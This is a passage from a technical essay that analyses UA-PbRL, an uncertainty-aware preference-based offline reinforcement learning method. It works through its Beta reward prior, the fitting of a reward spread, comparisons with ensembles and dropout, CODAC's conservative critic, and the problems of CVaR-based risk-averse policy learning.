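The width of the Beta distribution depends mainly on the number of votes and hardly at all on whether people disagree. If 100 votes split evenly, the belief is Beta(51, 51), and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.20, the same as Y's. An earlier workshop version by Xu, Yue and colleagues, *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), attributed the uncertainty to people's diverse backgrounds. But the 2025 paper attributes it to scarce comparisons, which suits a Beta distribution much better. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* extends the idea to policies that generate actions with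 diffusion models, and again gives different backgrounds as the motive. Distributional Preference Learning, a method for language models, also addresses that kind of disagreement.

Counting works when the same trajectory turns up repeatedly, as in a small grid. In a continuous environment hardly any two trajectories are identical, so Xu and colleagues train a transformer that reads a trajectory's states and actions and outputs a and b. For each trajectory the training objective is

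(expected log φ, summed over wins) + (expected log(1 − φ), summed over losses) − KL

The expectations are over the network's own Beta distribution. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far that distribution has moved from the starting belief, Beta(1, 1). If the network could choose a and b freely for each trajectory, the best values would be exactly the counted ones. The network's advantage over counting is that similar trajectories share parameters, so votes on one affect the belief about another.

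The objective printed in the paper subtracts log φ for a loss instead of adding log(1 − φ). Under that version, Y's 40 losses would cancel 40 of its wins and leave Beta(21, 1), the belief for a trajectory that had won 20 out of 20 comparisons. For a trajectory with more losses than wins, the printed objective has no maximum. This is probably a misprint, because training with it would fail visibly.

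Two other details could matter more because getting them wrong would cause no visible failure. First, the paper writes expectations over the comparisons where the formula above has sums. Averaging over a trajectory's comparisons would discard how many there were, which the belief should reflect. Second, the paper lists a "regularizer weight" of 0.1 for the Beta network. If this weight multiplies the KL term and the votes are summed, each vote counts as ten, and X's belief becomes Beta(31, 1).

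### The most probable reward

The next step combines the belief with the comparisons to get a posterior, as in Bayesian REX. Bayesian REX samples from its posterior, but Xu and colleagues look for the set of returns that maximizes theirs, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The prior is a density over φ, so it needs converting to a density over r. A small change in r changes φ by φ(1 − φ) times as much, which contributes one extra factor of φ and one of 1 − φ. The Beta prior becomes proportional to

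φ^a · (1 − φ)^b

This is the probability of winning a times and losing b times against an average opponent, so the prior is equivalent to a set of fictitious comparisons. Newman points this out for the flat case, a = b = 1, which adds one win and one loss. With those two added, X has 4 wins and 1 loss, and its MAP return is log 4, or about 1.39. The fictitious comparisons also connect all the trajectories through the average opponent, so a maximum always exists.

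No formula gives all the returns at once, so Xu and colleagues adapt Newman's iterative method. Write s = e^r for a trajectory's strength and sⱼ for an opponent's. The update is

new s = [ a/(s + 1) + Σ over wins of sⱼ/(s + sⱼ) ] / [ b/(s + 1) + Σ over losses of 1/(s + sⱼ) ]

The surprise of a result is the probability that the current strengths gave to the opposite result. The update multiplies s by the total surprise of the trajectory's wins and divides it by the total surprise of its losses. Both totals include the fictitious games. If a trajectory keeps winning when the current strengths predict a loss, its s rises, and it stops changing when the two totals are equal.

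For X with the flat prior and a starting strength of 1, every result has a surprise of 0.5. The surprises of the four wins add up to 2 and the loss has 0.5, so the new strength is 4. At that strength, each win has a surprise of 0.2 and the loss 0.8, so both totals are 0.8 and the iteration stops.

Xu and colleagues prove that the iteration converges to the MAP estimate from any starting point. They extend Newman's proof, changing one strength, s, at a time. The inequality log x ≤ x − 1 implies that the new log posterior is at least the old value plus the change in s times a factor that depends on the new s. The update rule chooses the new s that makes this factor zero, so no update can lower the posterior. Since the posterior has only one stationary point, the iteration must converge to it.

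### From trajectory returns to step rewards

UA-PbRL gets the step rewards for training the policy from a causal transformer, a network whose output at each step depends only on that step and the ones before it. For step t it outputs a mean μₜ and a standard deviation σₜ. After training the Beta network, Xu and colleagues repeat this loop:

1. Draw a reward for each step, rₜ = μₜ + σₜ · ε, where ε is standard normal noise, and add up the discounted rewards to get a sampled return.
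2. Obtain a and b for the trajectory from the Beta network.
3. Starting from the sampled return, apply the update rule K times. The result is the target.
4. Adjust the transformer to reduce the squared difference between the target and the sampled return.

Writing the random reward as a mean plus scaled noise is called the reparameterisation trick. It lets the training algorithm calculate how the loss would change with μₜ and σₜ, which it could not do through a reward sampled directly from its distribution.

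Under this procedure, the mean has a clear interpretation because it moves toward the MAP estimate, but σ is much harder to interpret. The problems below follow from the published formulas, although the paper does not include the calculations.

### Counting the same votes twice

The Beta prior is computed from the comparisons, and the posterior then multiplies it by the probability of the same comparisons, so each comparison is counted twice. The counted prior gives X 4 fictitious wins and 1 fictitious loss, and the posterior adds its 3 real wins. The total is 7 wins and 1 loss, so X's MAP return is log 7, or 1.95, instead of log 4. Y goes from 61 wins and 41 losses to 121 and 81, which barely changes its return.

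| Trajectory and use of votes | Resulting belief | MAP return | Mean return | Standard deviation | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, votes used once | Beta(4, 1) | 1.39 | 1.83 | 1.39 | −0.22 |
| Y, votes used once | Beta(61, 41) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| X, votes used twice | Beta(7, 1) | 1.95 | 2.45 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| Y, votes used twice | Beta(121, 81) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

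The prior was meant to hold down the estimates of trajectories with few votes, but compared with a flat prior it raises X's estimate by 0.56 and leaves Y's unchanged. Using the votes twice also reverses the risk-averse ranking, because X's CVaR is lower than Y's when its three wins count once but higher when they count as six.

The neural version can be better than this. If trajectories similar to X have won some comparisons and lost others, the network should give X a lower a and a higher b than X's three wins alone would, which adds new information about X. But the network also trained on X's wins, so some double counting remains. A designer could avoid it by keeping the flat prior, or by fitting the Beta network to half of the comparisons and using the other half in the posterior.

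### A spread left over from stopping early

If every starting point leads to the same maximum, as the convergence proof implies, then all the returns sampled for one trajectory produce the same target, and the targets have no spread for the network to learn.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues explain that they stop after a fixed number of updates, K, so different starting points end at slightly different targets. They describe these targets as distinct points within the posterior and say that the variance among them carries information about the posterior's variance. They argue that larger a and b reduce the influence of the recorded preferences and so leave a smaller variance.

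The less certain trajectory does get the more variable target, because the opponents' returns are also samples from the network and their noise passes into the target. A trajectory with 3 opponents averages out less of that noise than one with 100. If each opponent's return has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single update with the counted prior, starting from the MAP estimates, leaves a standard deviation of about 0.11 in X's target and about 0.025 in Y's.

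But the starting return contributes little. When all opponents are exactly average, the update reaches its final value in one step from any starting value. With the flat prior, X moves to 4 whether its strength starts at 1 or 9. If the three opponents have a strength of 3, starting returns of 0 and 3 become 2.06 and 2.14 after two updates, close to the limit of 2.13. The gap shrinks from 3 to 0.08, while the standard deviation of X's actual posterior is above 1.

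The leftover spread also doesn't depend on the amount of evidence the way a posterior's spread does. Multiplying a, b and all the vote counts by ten, with the same opponents and win proportions, makes both totals in the update rule ten times larger. Their ratio stays the same, so the iteration follows exactly the same path. The posterior becomes about three times narrower, but the spread among the targets doesn't change.

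How much spread remains depends on K, whose value the paper does not report. With the counted prior, an error common to all returns roughly halves at each update, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten. A flat prior on a heavily compared dataset converges much more slowly. In Newman's tests, the MAP version needed between 82 and 6,000 iterations on average, depending on the dataset, though to a strict tolerance. Stopping early could then leave a lot of variation, but its size would reflect how slowly the iteration converges as well as how little information people had given.

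### Why squared error shrinks the spread

Even if the targets did vary like posterior samples, the loss would not pass this variation on to σ. Let the network give a trajectory's return a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and let the target have mean m and a variance v that is unrelated to the noise in the sampled return. The expected squared difference is

(m − μ)² + σ² + v

The network cannot change v, and the way to minimise the rest is μ = m and σ = 0. If the target partly follows the sampled return because the iteration stopped early, the penalty on σ² gets smaller but the best σ is still zero. A Gaussian likelihood behaves differently. Its expected loss, apart from a constant, is

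log σ + [ (m − μ)² + v ] / (2σ²)

When μ = m, this is smallest at σ² = v, so the network learns the variance of its targets, as Xu and colleagues' argument requires.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, where they trained reward models for language models to output a mean and a spread for ratings such as helpfulness. They show that with squared error on sampled scores, the gradient reduces the spread for every input. In practice the spread fell to about 0.01, while models trained with a Gaussian likelihood kept a reasonable variance.

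Liu, Du and colleagues (2023) warn of the same collapse under a different loss in *PEARL*, which Xu and colleagues cite for their Gaussian rewards. Their loss scores sampled rewards by how well the samples predict the preference labels. Noisy samples predict badly, so training drives the variance toward zero. To prevent this, they add a penalty whenever the entropy of a reward, ½ log(2πeσ²), falls below a chosen level. UA-PbRL's printed loss has no such term. Even with the penalty, the overall size of the spread is not a measurement, because the designer chooses the entropy level.

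Lou and colleagues interpret the spread σ in a UA-PbRL model, when trained with squared error, as the model's familiarity with an input. Training shrinks σ a little with each example, so σ stays large where similar examples are rare. Familiarity is related to epistemic uncertainty, and σ probably orders X and Y correctly.

Its scale is arbitrary, though. Suppose each comparison processed in training reduces the spread for that trajectory by 1%. After one pass through the data, X's spread is at 97% of its initial value and Y's is at 37%. After five passes they are at 86% and 0.7%, so their ratio has risen from 2.7 to about 130. The ratio of the posterior standard deviations is 6.8 however long the network trains. A CVaR computed from σ would therefore depend on the number of training passes and the learning rate, neither of which measures what people prefer.

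Better results on the main task don't show that a learned spread measures uncertainty well, because noise in the rewards can help for other reasons. On a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, Lou and colleagues' squared-error version scored 92.9, against 92.0 for a version without a spread and 91.7 for the likelihood version. They credit the noise with making the model more robust, but they used the likelihood version whenever they needed to measure uncertainty. In Liu and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, where about a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, modelling rewards as distributions raised the average success rate from 71.2% to 78.1%, even though the policies were not risk-averse.

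A simple repair is to draw φ for each trajectory from a Beta belief that uses the votes once, convert it to log-odds, and fit the network to these draws with a Gaussian likelihood. The spread would then approach the posterior standard deviation. Changing only the loss would not be enough, because fully converged MAP targets have no spread to fit. The result would still be imperfect because X's log-odds have a long upper tail. At α = 0.1, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of −0.6, whereas the true value is −0.2.

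### The Gridworld test

Xu and colleagues checked the learned rewards in three small grids where the expected pattern was known. They trained one policy to take a longer, safe route and another to take a shorter, risky route through a corner with random moves, and recorded 500 trajectories from each. The dataset has 5,000 comparisons between segments of 8 steps. The researchers set a 60% chance that a segment from the risky policy would win, rather than collecting preferences from people.

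The number of comparisons per segment varied widely. In the first grid, 10% of the segments appeared in at most 3 comparisons and 90% in at most 11, while the most common segment appeared in 1,277. After training, the cells of that grid fell into two clear groups.

| Cells in the first grid | Mean reward per step | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | −0.054 to −0.051 | 0.000 to 0.003 |
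| Risky route | −0.010 to 0.007 | 0.046 to 0.088 |

The means are about right. A gap of 0.052 per step adds up to 0.42 over 8 steps, close to the gap of log 1.5, or 0.41, implied by a 60% preference. The standard deviation is also larger on the risky route, as intended. The contrast is weaker in the third grid, where the standard deviation ranges from 0.008 to 0.042 on the safe route and from 0.061 to 0.104 on the risky one.

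The size of the spread is harder to interpret. A standard deviation of 0.08 per step gives about 0.23 for an 8-step segment if the noise is independent at each step, or 0.64 if all steps share it. If each segment's reward were estimated only from its own 3 to 11 comparisons, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 to 1.0. But the segments from the risky corner resemble one another, and together they appear in thousands of comparisons. If 2,500 of those comparisons are between a risky segment and a safe one, the standard deviation of the gap between the two groups is only about 0.04. The comparisons therefore determine the average reward of the risky route quite well, but leave it uncertain whether one path through the corner is better than another.

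The paper also doesn't specify how the standard deviation for a cell was calculated. It could be just the network's own σ, or it could also include variation between predictions for the same cell, which can differ because the transformer's output depends on the path that led there. Many paths lead to a cell in the risky corner and few to a cell on the safe route, so this variation alone would produce some contrast between their standard deviations.

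Xu and colleagues also raised the probability that a risky segment wins from 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8. The difference in mean reward grew, but the difference in variance stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the uncertainty comes mainly from the offline dataset rather than the strength of the preference. A proper posterior would behave similarly, since for a fixed and large number of votes the standard deviation of the log-odds grows by only about 22% between 0.6 and 0.8. But a spread that measures familiarity would also be stable, because the number of times each segment appears doesn't change. Training for twice as long would distinguish the two explanations, because the posterior's spread would not change while the familiarity measure would shrink.

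### Ensembles and dropout

Most other methods estimate reward uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. The models have the same design but start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders. Sometimes each model also trains on its own random resample of the data. The models should agree where the comparisons determine the reward, and their different starting weights should lead them to disagree elsewhere.

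There are several ways to measure disagreement among ensemble members. If three members predict returns of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.2 for a trajectory, the standard deviation is 0.75 and the largest gap is 1.8. Lou and colleagues use the largest gap among three models, or alternatively the largest variance that any member predicts. The largest gap grows on average with the number of members, even if the underlying disagreement is the same, so it is not directly comparable between ensembles of different sizes. For normally distributed predictions, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three members and 2.3 with five.

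An estimate of reward uncertainty can be used to seek out uncertain behaviour or to avoid it. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) steers an online learner toward behaviour whose reward is uncertain, because new preference labels can then resolve the uncertainty. *UBP2* also directs exploration, using ensembles of reward, dynamics and value models together. An offline learner has to avoid uncertain behaviour or leave it out of training. *LEASE* (2024) leaves it out of training. It generates extra trajectories with a learned model of the environment, labels them with its reward model, and keeps only labels with high confidence and low variance.

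An ensemble of five, the size that Xu and colleagues use in their baselines, takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one model. This is manageable for small robot tasks but a serious burden for language models with billions of parameters, and Lou and colleagues use only three members of 8 billion parameters each. They report that the members disagreed more on long multiplications than on ordinary requests, and that accuracy rose when uncertain predictions were discarded. The first finding rests on few examples, since their appendix lists three multiplications and three ordinary requests.

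A more basic weakness is that disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between members. If every member overestimates a return by 2 and individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate will be about 0.3. Adding members won't help, because averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared one. Lou and colleagues' three models start from the same pretrained network and use the same dataset, so they share any gaps in either.

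This can happen simply because a trajectory has few comparisons, as X does. Suppose each member trains on a bootstrap resample, which draws comparisons from the dataset at random with replacement. X never loses in the data, so it wins every comparison in any resample that includes it. About 5% of resamples leave X out, and in the other 95% training pushes its estimated return upward. The members can then agree closely that X is excellent. Y's win rate varies from one resample to the next, and its log-odds vary by about 0.20, which matches the posterior. A bootstrap ensemble therefore estimates uncertainty accurately for Y, which has 100 comparisons, but is overconfident about X, which has only 3 and is where the uncertainty estimate matters most.

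Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random selection of internal units, and repeating the prediction with different selections gives a set of rewards whose spread serves as the uncertainty. Training costs no more than for a single model, though each estimate takes several passes through the network. (Xu and colleagues' reward transformer also has dropout layers, so some of the variation in its sampled rewards may come from them.)

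The spread from dropout need not depend on the number of comparisons. Take a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Σ wᵢxᵢ, and switch off each term with probability p, scaling up the rest to keep the mean unchanged. The variance of the prediction is then

p / (1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

More data affect the dropout variance only through the weights. A trajectory that won 3 of 4 comparisons and one that won 75 of 100 can lead to the same weights, and dropout then gives both the same uncertainty. Raising the dropout rate p from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the variance by 2.25 with no new comparisons.

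Xu and colleagues similarly object that, for ensembles and dropout, the link between the estimated spread and uncertainty in human preferences remains largely unexplained. Their Beta belief has such a link because its width comes directly from the votes. The method's weakness is in the later steps, which reduce the belief to a single most probable return and then fit σ with a loss that favours zero.

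## Training the policy on fixed data

UA-PbRL's reward model gives every recorded step a mean reward and a standard deviation. To train a policy, Xu and colleagues use these to draw a reward for each step, learn the distribution of the total reward that follows each action, and favour actions whose totals are rarely low. Most of this method comes from CODAC, the algorithm in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021), which assumes that the data include the true rewards.

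### From single steps to a distribution of returns

A critic is a network that predicts the return after taking action a in state s. An ordinary critic predicts only the average. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution, Z(s, a), and learns it from single steps through the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γ Z(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. Suppose γ = 1, r is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the return from the next state onward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The critic's new distribution for the step then assigns probability 0.25 to each of the returns 1, 3, 11 and 13. An ordinary critic would store only the average, 7.

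For a fixed policy, repeating this update makes any initial guess converge to the correct distribution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. UA-PbRL uses γ = 0.99, so halving the error takes at most 69 rounds.

The critic in UA-PbRL stores each distribution as 32 quantiles. If their levels are evenly spaced, only three lie in the worst tenth, so the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1 rests on three numbers. The critic learns the quantiles by quantile regression. For the quantile at level u, the loss per unit of error is 1 − u when the guess is above the sampled target and u when it is below. At u = 0.1, the penalty for guessing too high is nine times as large as for guessing too low, and the average loss is lowest when a tenth of the targets lie below the guess.

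CODAC and UA-PbRL smooth this loss near zero with a method due to Huber. For an error δ and a threshold κ, the loss is

- weight × δ² / (2κ) if |δ| is at most κ
- weight × (|δ| − κ/2) if |δ| is larger

where the weight is u or 1 − u as before. The smoothing has a side effect when returns vary by much less than κ, because nearly every error then falls in the squared part. For normally distributed returns, the output for level 0.1 settles about 0.86 standard deviations below the mean, when the true quantile is 1.28 below. The next update then uses the narrowed distribution as its target, so the narrowing compounds. UA-PbRL sets κ = 1. On the log-odds scale of rewards learned from comparisons, 1 is already a large gap, so spreads well below 1 are plausible and the critic may understate the tail.

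### Lowering the value of actions absent from the data

The spread of a distributional critic's predictions reflects randomness in rewards, transitions and the policy, but not uncertainty from a lack of data. If an action appears only once in the data, with a lucky outcome, the critic can learn a narrow distribution around a high value. Ma and colleagues point out that the policy then exploits this error, which is another case of optimisation favouring overestimated actions.

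CODAC's remedy is a penalty that an earlier method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), applied to average returns. CODAC applies it to every quantile. If θ(s, a) is the predicted quantile at some level, the critic minimises

quantile loss + c · [ average over recorded states of log Σₐ exp θ(s, a) − average over recorded pairs of θ(s, a) ]

with the bracket averaged over all levels. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The term log Σ exp is a soft version of the maximum, so the bracket compares the highest predicted values in a state with the values of the actions that the data contain. Suppose a state has one recorded action with a predicted quantile of 5 and one unrecorded action with 9. The soft maximum is 9.02 and the bracket is 4.02. Its gradient pushes the unrecorded action's quantile down with a force of 0.98 and the recorded one's up with the same force.

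For a finite problem with no network involved, Ma and colleagues solve for the effect of one update exactly. In the version with squared errors, the penalty lowers every quantile of an action by

(c / 2) · (μ − β) / β

where β is how often the data contain the action in that state and μ is how often an optimiser chasing high values would choose it. Say the data contain action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, the optimiser would choose them equally often, and c = 2. All of B's quantiles fall by 1.5 and all of A's rise by 0.375. The distributions move without widening, so B's mean and its CVaR fall by the same amount.

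In their main theorem, Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes every predicted quantile a lower bound on the true one, with high probability. The theorem requires the shift to be downward for every action, which is not the case for A. They note that adding a constant to the shift solves this, but the formula they train with has no such constant. That formula therefore loses the guarantee of a lower bound, though it still widens the gap between common and rare actions.

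The theorem is also of little use for choosing c. Its error term has the smallest density of the return distribution in the denominator, and that density cannot exceed 1 divided by the range of possible returns. With 100 states, four actions and 100 records of each state-action pair, the error term at 95% confidence is therefore at least seven times that range.

In practice, the critic does underestimate returns, sometimes by a lot. Ma and colleagues compared its predictions with the returns of actual runs on three datasets for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. On one dataset the critic predicted 55.7 and the true average was 240.2; on another it predicted 39.7 and the true average was 370. In a version with random penalties, it predicted a CVaR of −127.8, but the measured value was 265.3. A designer can use such a critic to rank actions, but not to estimate how bad the worst episodes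 will be. Dropping the penalty is even worse, as it cut normalised scores on three datasets from 94–112 to 6–26.

Whether penalising all the quantiles beats penalising the average is less clear. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) compared the two on a scheduling problem, with everything else held equal. At its best setting, CODAC's penalty on all the quantiles left the average gap to the best known schedules 1.59% larger than penalising the average did, and its strongest setting made training unstable. But the goal was a good average result, and the paper leaves open whether a risk-averse goal would benefit.

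The penalty depends on how often an action appears in the data, not on human judgements. An action recorded a thousand times but never compared with another receives no penalty. Any caution about such actions must come from the reward distribution.

### Why the worst tail at each step is the wrong tail

With a distributional critic, a policy can be made risk-averse by choosing, in each state, the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR, as CODAC does. Lim and Malik prove in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that this rule can miss the policy with the best CVaR over the whole episode, even when that policy needs no memory.

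In one of their counterexamples, with numbers filled in, an episode begins with a coin flip. Heads gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Tails gives no reward and leads to a choice between a sure 0.1 and a second coin flip for 1 or 0. Let α = 0.4. At that choice, the worst 40% of the second flip's outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0 and the rule selects the sure 0.1. The worst 40% of whole episodes then all return 0.1, for a CVaR of 0.1. A policy that always takes the second flip gets 0 in a quarter of episodes and 1 in the rest, so its CVaR is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 1) / 0.4 = 0.375.

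The mistake is using the same α at both moments. Only half of all episodes reach the choice, so the worst 40% of all episodes make up 80% of the episodes that reach it. At α = 0.8, the second flip has a CVaR of 0.375, which is higher than the sure 0.1.

The rule doesn't optimise the stepwise tail measure either. Suppose the policy must choose at the start between a sure 0.1 and committing to both flips. The flips are worth 0 under the stepwise measure, so the sure 0.1 is optimal, but the distributional critic assigns them 0.375, so the rule selects the flips.

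A second example from Lim and Malik has three consecutive decisions, each between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. For α between roughly 0.65 and 0.8, the best policy takes the noisier reward all three times, because independent noise partly cancels over the episode. The per-step rule takes the less noisy reward at the last decision, because no later rewards remain to offset the noise. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* also applies CVaR to the remaining return.

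### A running threshold

The repair starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the best value over b of b − E[(b − X)⁺] / α. Once b is fixed, maximising CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall below b, which is an ordinary average. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), show how to minimise it step by step. (They work with costs, so the signs here are reversed.) If the first reward is r and the return after it is X′, then

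(b − r − γX′)⁺ = γ · ((b − r)/γ − X′)⁺

The remaining problem has the same form as the original, with (b − r)/γ in place of b. The policy therefore needs only the state and one additional number as input, no matter how long the history is.

Suppose γ = 1 and the starting threshold is 5, and the policy reaches a state where it can choose between 3 for sure and an even chance of 0 or 10.

| Reward so far | Threshold now | Shortfall of the sure 3 | Expected shortfall of 0 or 10 | Choice |
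|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | sure 3 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 | either |
| −3 | 8 | 5 | 4 | gamble |

After a reward of 6, the episode has already cleared its threshold. The CVaR objective does not depend on how far an outcome exceeds the threshold, so both actions are equally acceptable, and a designer would want to break such ties in favour of the higher mean. After a bad start, the policy chooses the gamble, since the sure 3 would leave the episode far below the threshold anyway. When the threshold exceeds every possible outcome, the expected shortfall equals the threshold minus the mean, so the policy is effectively risk-neutral rather than risk-seeking.

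This may be unwelcome to someone who wants a robot to stay careful after an early mishap. It is also why static CVaR is not time-consistent, although Xu and colleagues give time consistency as a reason for using it. Bäuerle and Ott offer a time-consistent interpretation in which the designer fixes the starting threshold instead of α, so the policy pursues one target throughout.

No policy that depends only on the state can make the choices in the table. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), most policy-gradient methods for CVaR still search only among such policies.

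The starting threshold must also be optimised. Bäuerle and Ott minimise over all its possible values. Lim and Malik describe a loop that takes less computation. It finds the best policy for the current threshold, resets the threshold to that policy's α-quantile, and repeats. However, it can stop at a suboptimal policy. Suppose α = 0.5, and one policy always returns 0 while another returns −1 with probability 0.05 and 10 otherwise. At a starting threshold of 0, the first policy has no shortfall and the second has a shortfall of 0.05, so the loop picks the first. That policy's α-quantile is also 0, so the threshold doesn't change and the loop stops, even though the first policy's CVaR is 0 and the second's is 8.9.

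Discounting causes a further difficulty in long episodes, because every step divides the threshold by γ. At γ = 0.99, a gap between the threshold and the return so far grows 416-fold over 600 steps, the longest episode in UA-PbRL's PointMaze tasks. Late in such an episode, the threshold is nearly always far above or far below any return the policy can still get, and the policy's choices become risk-neutral or arbitrary. Late rewards still count as much as early ones in the evaluation, because Xu and colleagues score their policies on undiscounted totals.

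Lim and Malik build the threshold into distributional learning. Their agent chooses its first action by CVaR, sets the threshold to the α-quantile of that action's return, and then chooses actions to minimize the expected shortfall below the threshold. The critic stores one return distribution for each state and action. This is enough when the best policy does not depend on the threshold, but in general later actions depend on it, and therefore so does the return distribution. Lim and Malik leave open whether the learning rule always converges.

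The experiments still favour the threshold rule over the per-step rule. In one task, policies learned when to exercise stock options from 2005 to 2015 prices and were tested on prices from 2016 to 2019. The threshold rule had the better CVaR across risk levels, most clearly at low α. In the Atari game Asterix, the per-step rule did worse than a risk-neutral learner on both the mean and CVaR at α = 0.25, though that comparison used only three random seeds.

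### What UA-PbRL prints

After training and freezing the reward model, Xu and colleagues process the recorded trajectories one at a time:

1. Draw a reward for every step of the trajectory from the reward model.
2. Update the critic's quantiles toward r + γZ(s′, a′), and apply CODAC's penalty.
3. Set the starting threshold to the α-quantile of the return, averaged over the policy's own first actions, and update it along the trajectory with the drawn rewards.
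4. At each state, move the policy toward the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the current threshold.

The default risk level is 0.1. The policy objective is the one from Lim and Malik, and the surrounding text describes a state extended by the threshold. But the algorithm box gives the policy as π(a|s), which takes only the state as input, without the threshold. If the code follows the box, the training signal in a given state will sometimes favour the sure 3 and sometimes the gamble, depending on the trajectory's past rewards, and the network will learn a compromise between them. Bäuerle and Ott's optimality result would not apply to that policy.

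Supplying the threshold as an input is a small change, and it suits offline data. Because the threshold does not affect how the environment behaves, a learner can pair the same recorded step with many thresholds and get a training example from each.

Running the policy is harder, because the threshold falls by the reward just earned and preference-based learning doesn't supply that reward. The reward model would have to run alongside the policy and estimate it. If the estimate is wrong, the policy may become less cautious after a reward of 6 that it didn't earn. Using random draws would be worse, since the policy would then respond to noise. When the uncertainty is about the reward function itself, the policy should keep a running threshold for each candidate reward function, because the same history has a different total reward under each.

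The printed critic update for UA-PbRL also differs from CODAC's in that it takes the next action a′ from the recording instead of drawing it from the current policy. The critic therefore predicts the returns when the policy takes one action and the recorded behaviour follows. Suppose half the recordings that enter a corridor leave it safely for a return of 5 and half go on to a return of −20. With recorded next actions, entering has a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.1, even if the new policy would always leave safely. Using recorded actions also has advantages. The critic never has to evaluate an unrecorded action at s′, and it needs only one distribution per state and action because the recorded behaviour didn't depend on a threshold. Xu and colleagues say they rely mainly on CODAC for policy learning, so their code may draw a′ from the policy.

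### Noise that cancels and errors that persist

The larger difficulty is with the reward draws, because an error in the reward function lasts the whole episode, while noise drawn independently at each step mostly cancels out.

For T steps whose reward errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the total is

σ² · (T + T(T − 1)ρ)

With T = 100 steps and a reward error of standard deviation σ = 0.1 at each step, the standard deviation of the return is 1 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 10 if all steps share one error (ρ = 1). For normal errors, CVaR at α = 0.1 is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations, so the penalty for uncertainty is about 1.8 with independent errors and 17.5 with a shared error. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the penalty to 5.8.

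Whether reward errors are independent or shared can change the policy's decision. For example, a familiar route might be worth 20, and a route with few preference judgments might be worth 25 on average. If the errors are independent, the second route has a CVaR of 23.2, and a policy with α = 0.1 takes it. If the errors are shared, its CVaR is only 7.5, so the policy takes the familiar route.

Independent noise also makes long exposure look safer than short exposure. Suppose the reward per step is 0.05 higher in the unfamiliar region than in the familiar one, and σ = 0.1. The advantage grows in proportion to T but the penalty only in proportion to √T, so beyond 12 steps the risk-averse policy prefers the unfamiliar region, and the preference strengthens with longer stays. If the error is shared across steps, both grow in proportion to T, and the policy avoids the unfamiliar region however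 long the stay.

UA-PbRL's formulas suggest that each step gets its own noise draw ε, though the paper doesn't state this outright. The network computes μₜ and σₜ only from states and actions, not from the rewards already drawn, and the paper describes a separate normal distribution for every step.

The learned rewards in the first Gridworld map show how much this could matter. Ten steps on the safe route, at about −0.052 each, total −0.52. Ten steps on the risky route average about 0 each, with a standard deviation near 0.08, so the CVaR of their total at α = 0.1 is about −0.44 if the noise is independent across steps and −1.40 if the steps share one error. With independent noise, CVaR would therefore favour the risky route, and the safe route's greater length would strengthen that preference. Xu and colleagues report that their policy takes the safe route. If they ran the method as printed,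 something besides the reward noise probably kept the policy off the risky route, such as CODAC's penalty on sparsely recorded actions.

UA-PbRL's squared-error loss does not make σₜ match the uncertainty of segment totals. The reward model trains on the totals of whole segments, so a loss that did this could in principle increase σₜ until the independent draws added up to the right uncertainty for a segment. The spread would then be too small only over episodes longer than a segment. PointMaze has segments of 100 steps and episodes of up to 600, so the spread over a full episode would be too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, instead of 10 or more.

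### Keeping one reward function for the whole episode

The natural correction, drawing one complete reward function for the entire trajectory, would not by itself change what the critic learns. For UA-PbRL, the simplest version would use a single ε for all the steps. Suppose there are two steps whose rewards are both +1 or both −1, with equal probability, so the true total is 2 or −2. At the second step, the critic learns that the remaining return is +1 or −1. At the first step, it adds the reward drawn there to a randomly chosen quantile of that distribution, which loses the link between the two rewards. It therefore learns a total of 2, 0 or −2 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. At α = 0.5, the true CVaR is −2, but the critic's is −1. Over 100 steps, the learned standard deviation would still be 1.

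Three changes would keep the errors together:

- **A critic for each reward function.** Draw, say, 20 reward functions from a posterior or an ensemble, and train a critic on each for the same policy. The CVaR of the 20 means is then BROIL's measure, and pooling all the quantiles gives CVaR over episodes. The cost is up to 20 times as much critic training, though one network could take the reward function's index as an extra input.
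- **Whole-trajectory totals.** Add up the drawn rewards from each step to the end of the recording and fit the critic to the sums. These evaluate the recorded behaviour instead of the new policy, but so does UA-PbRL's printed update.
- **A deduction at every step.** Replace each reward by μₜ − 1.755σₜ and train an ordinary risk-neutral policy. Over the 100 steps this deducts 17.5, as a fully shared error would.

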